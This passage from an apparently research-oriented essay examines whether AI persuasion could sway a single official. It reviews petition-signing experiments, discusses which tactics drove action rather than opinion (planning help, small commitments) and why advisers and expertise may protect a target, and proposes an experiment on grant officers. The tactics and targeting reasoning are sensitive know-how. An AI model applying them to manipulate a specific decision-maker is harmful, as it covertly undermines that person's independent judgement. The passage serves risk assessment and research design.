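A persuader who targets a decision-maker wants a particular decision, and changing the person's opinion is only one way to get it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether the methods that change opinions also change what people do. Their two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. A model tried to get participants to sign a real petition, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the treatment of pigs, while a control group chatted about neutral topics such as recycling. To sign, people had to give their name and email address on a separate site and accept updates from the organization behind the petition.

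The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The researchers also tested whether the versions of the persuader that changed opinions most won the most signatures. The correlation between opinion change and signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

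With so few versions to compare, the correlations alone are weak evidence. A rough calculation gives an interval from about −0.5 to 0.55 for the first and from −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a moderate link is still possible. Other results in the same experiments make a stronger case that opinions and actions respond to different things:

- Telling the model to give facts about the issue worked among the best for opinions, but produced the fewest extra signatures of the eight strategies (16.2 points). Letting the model combine all the strategies produced the most (23.7).
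- How much people said they had learned closely tracked the change in opinion across versions (a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment), but not the change in signing (−0.15).
- Opinions moved mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who did.

An official who privately favours a decision but keeps putting it off may therefore be an easier target than one who opposes it. A persuader would only have to get her to act, for example by helping her plan when to do it or by asking for a small commitment first. Both methods won more signatures than facts did. The result also weakens forecasts about such a target that are based on the trends for model size, because researchers measured those trends with opinion ratings. If the correlation is really near zero, a model that scores five points higher on opinions might not lead to any more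 decisions.

It is less clear that the effect would be as large on an official's decision as it was on petition signing. Signing a petition takes a minute and nobody asks the signer to defend it, while an official has to justify a decision to colleagues, and perhaps to a court. The strategies also won similar numbers of signatures, so Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a persuader's main obstacle may be getting people to engage at all. That could be harder with a busy official than it was with paid volunteers.

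### A guarded expert with advisers

Some evidence suggests that knowledge offers a little protection. In the expert study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew little about the issue (the 25th percentile) and 5.4 among those who knew more (the 75th). But the better-informed quarter of an online panel still knows far less than an official who has worked on the subject for twenty years. In the *Levers* experiments, participants who initially opposed the position being argued moved further than the average person, though probably few of them had defended their view in public.

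Advisers probably matter more. Unlike most participants, an official can ask a colleague about a claim before she answers. Hackenburg et al. note in the expert study that messages from people we know can be unusually effective, which gives the colleague an advantage. They also warn that the AI's lead over strangers may not extend to persuaders the audience already trusts. How much a second opinion reduces the AI's effect is unknown.

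Having only one target also makes the persuader's job harder. A campaign that talks to a million people can rely on the average effect, even if many of them don't move. Suppose a conversation moves people by 13 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 across individuals. About one person in ten would then not move or would move the wrong way. A campaign can ignore those people, but a persuader that needs one particular official can't replace her if she is one of them. She may also stop listening for good if she notices the attempt.

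### The missing experiment

An experiment on this question would need real decision-makers, several weeks and a decision that matters to them. For example, grant officers could divide real money between projects of similar merit, so that no outcome would do harm. Each officer would agree beforehand to let the researchers use her past decisions, writing and perhaps some emails, and she could consult colleagues as usual. The table shows one possible design, which randomly assigns each officer to one of six groups.

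| Group | Persuasive conversations | Personal records | Memory of past conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None, six neutral ones | No | No |
| Single | One, after five neutral ones | No | No |
| Repeated | Six | No | No |
| Repeated with records | Six | Yes | No |
| Repeated with memory | Six | No | Yes |
| Repeated with both | Six | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the single and repeated groups would show whether earlier conversations add anything to the last one. Comparing the final four groups would show what records and memory contribute, separately and together. The researchers would record opinions and the division of the money, then ask for both again some months later.

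If ratings vary as much as in the earlier calculations (a standard deviation of 20 points), 250 people per group would be enough to detect a 5-point difference between two groups. Pooling the last four groups would allow the experiment to detect a gain of about 3.5 points from personal records. It would miss a gain of 0.43 points, but a gain that small would hardly matter for one official. Testing whether records help more when the model also has memory would be harder, because the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 7 points.

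That makes 1,500 experts, and many would drop out. Akbulut and colleagues lost about 10 percent of their participants over five consecutive days, but about two-thirds of the people who registered for the Italian study never finished its four weeks. If losses were as high as in the Italian study, the researchers would have to recruit about 4,500 experts. The participants would also know that an AI might try to persuade them. They would therefore be more guarded than an unsuspecting official, and the experiment would probably understate the effect of a hidden campaign. Hiding the purpose would avoid that problem but repeat the mistake of the Zurich researchers on Reddit.
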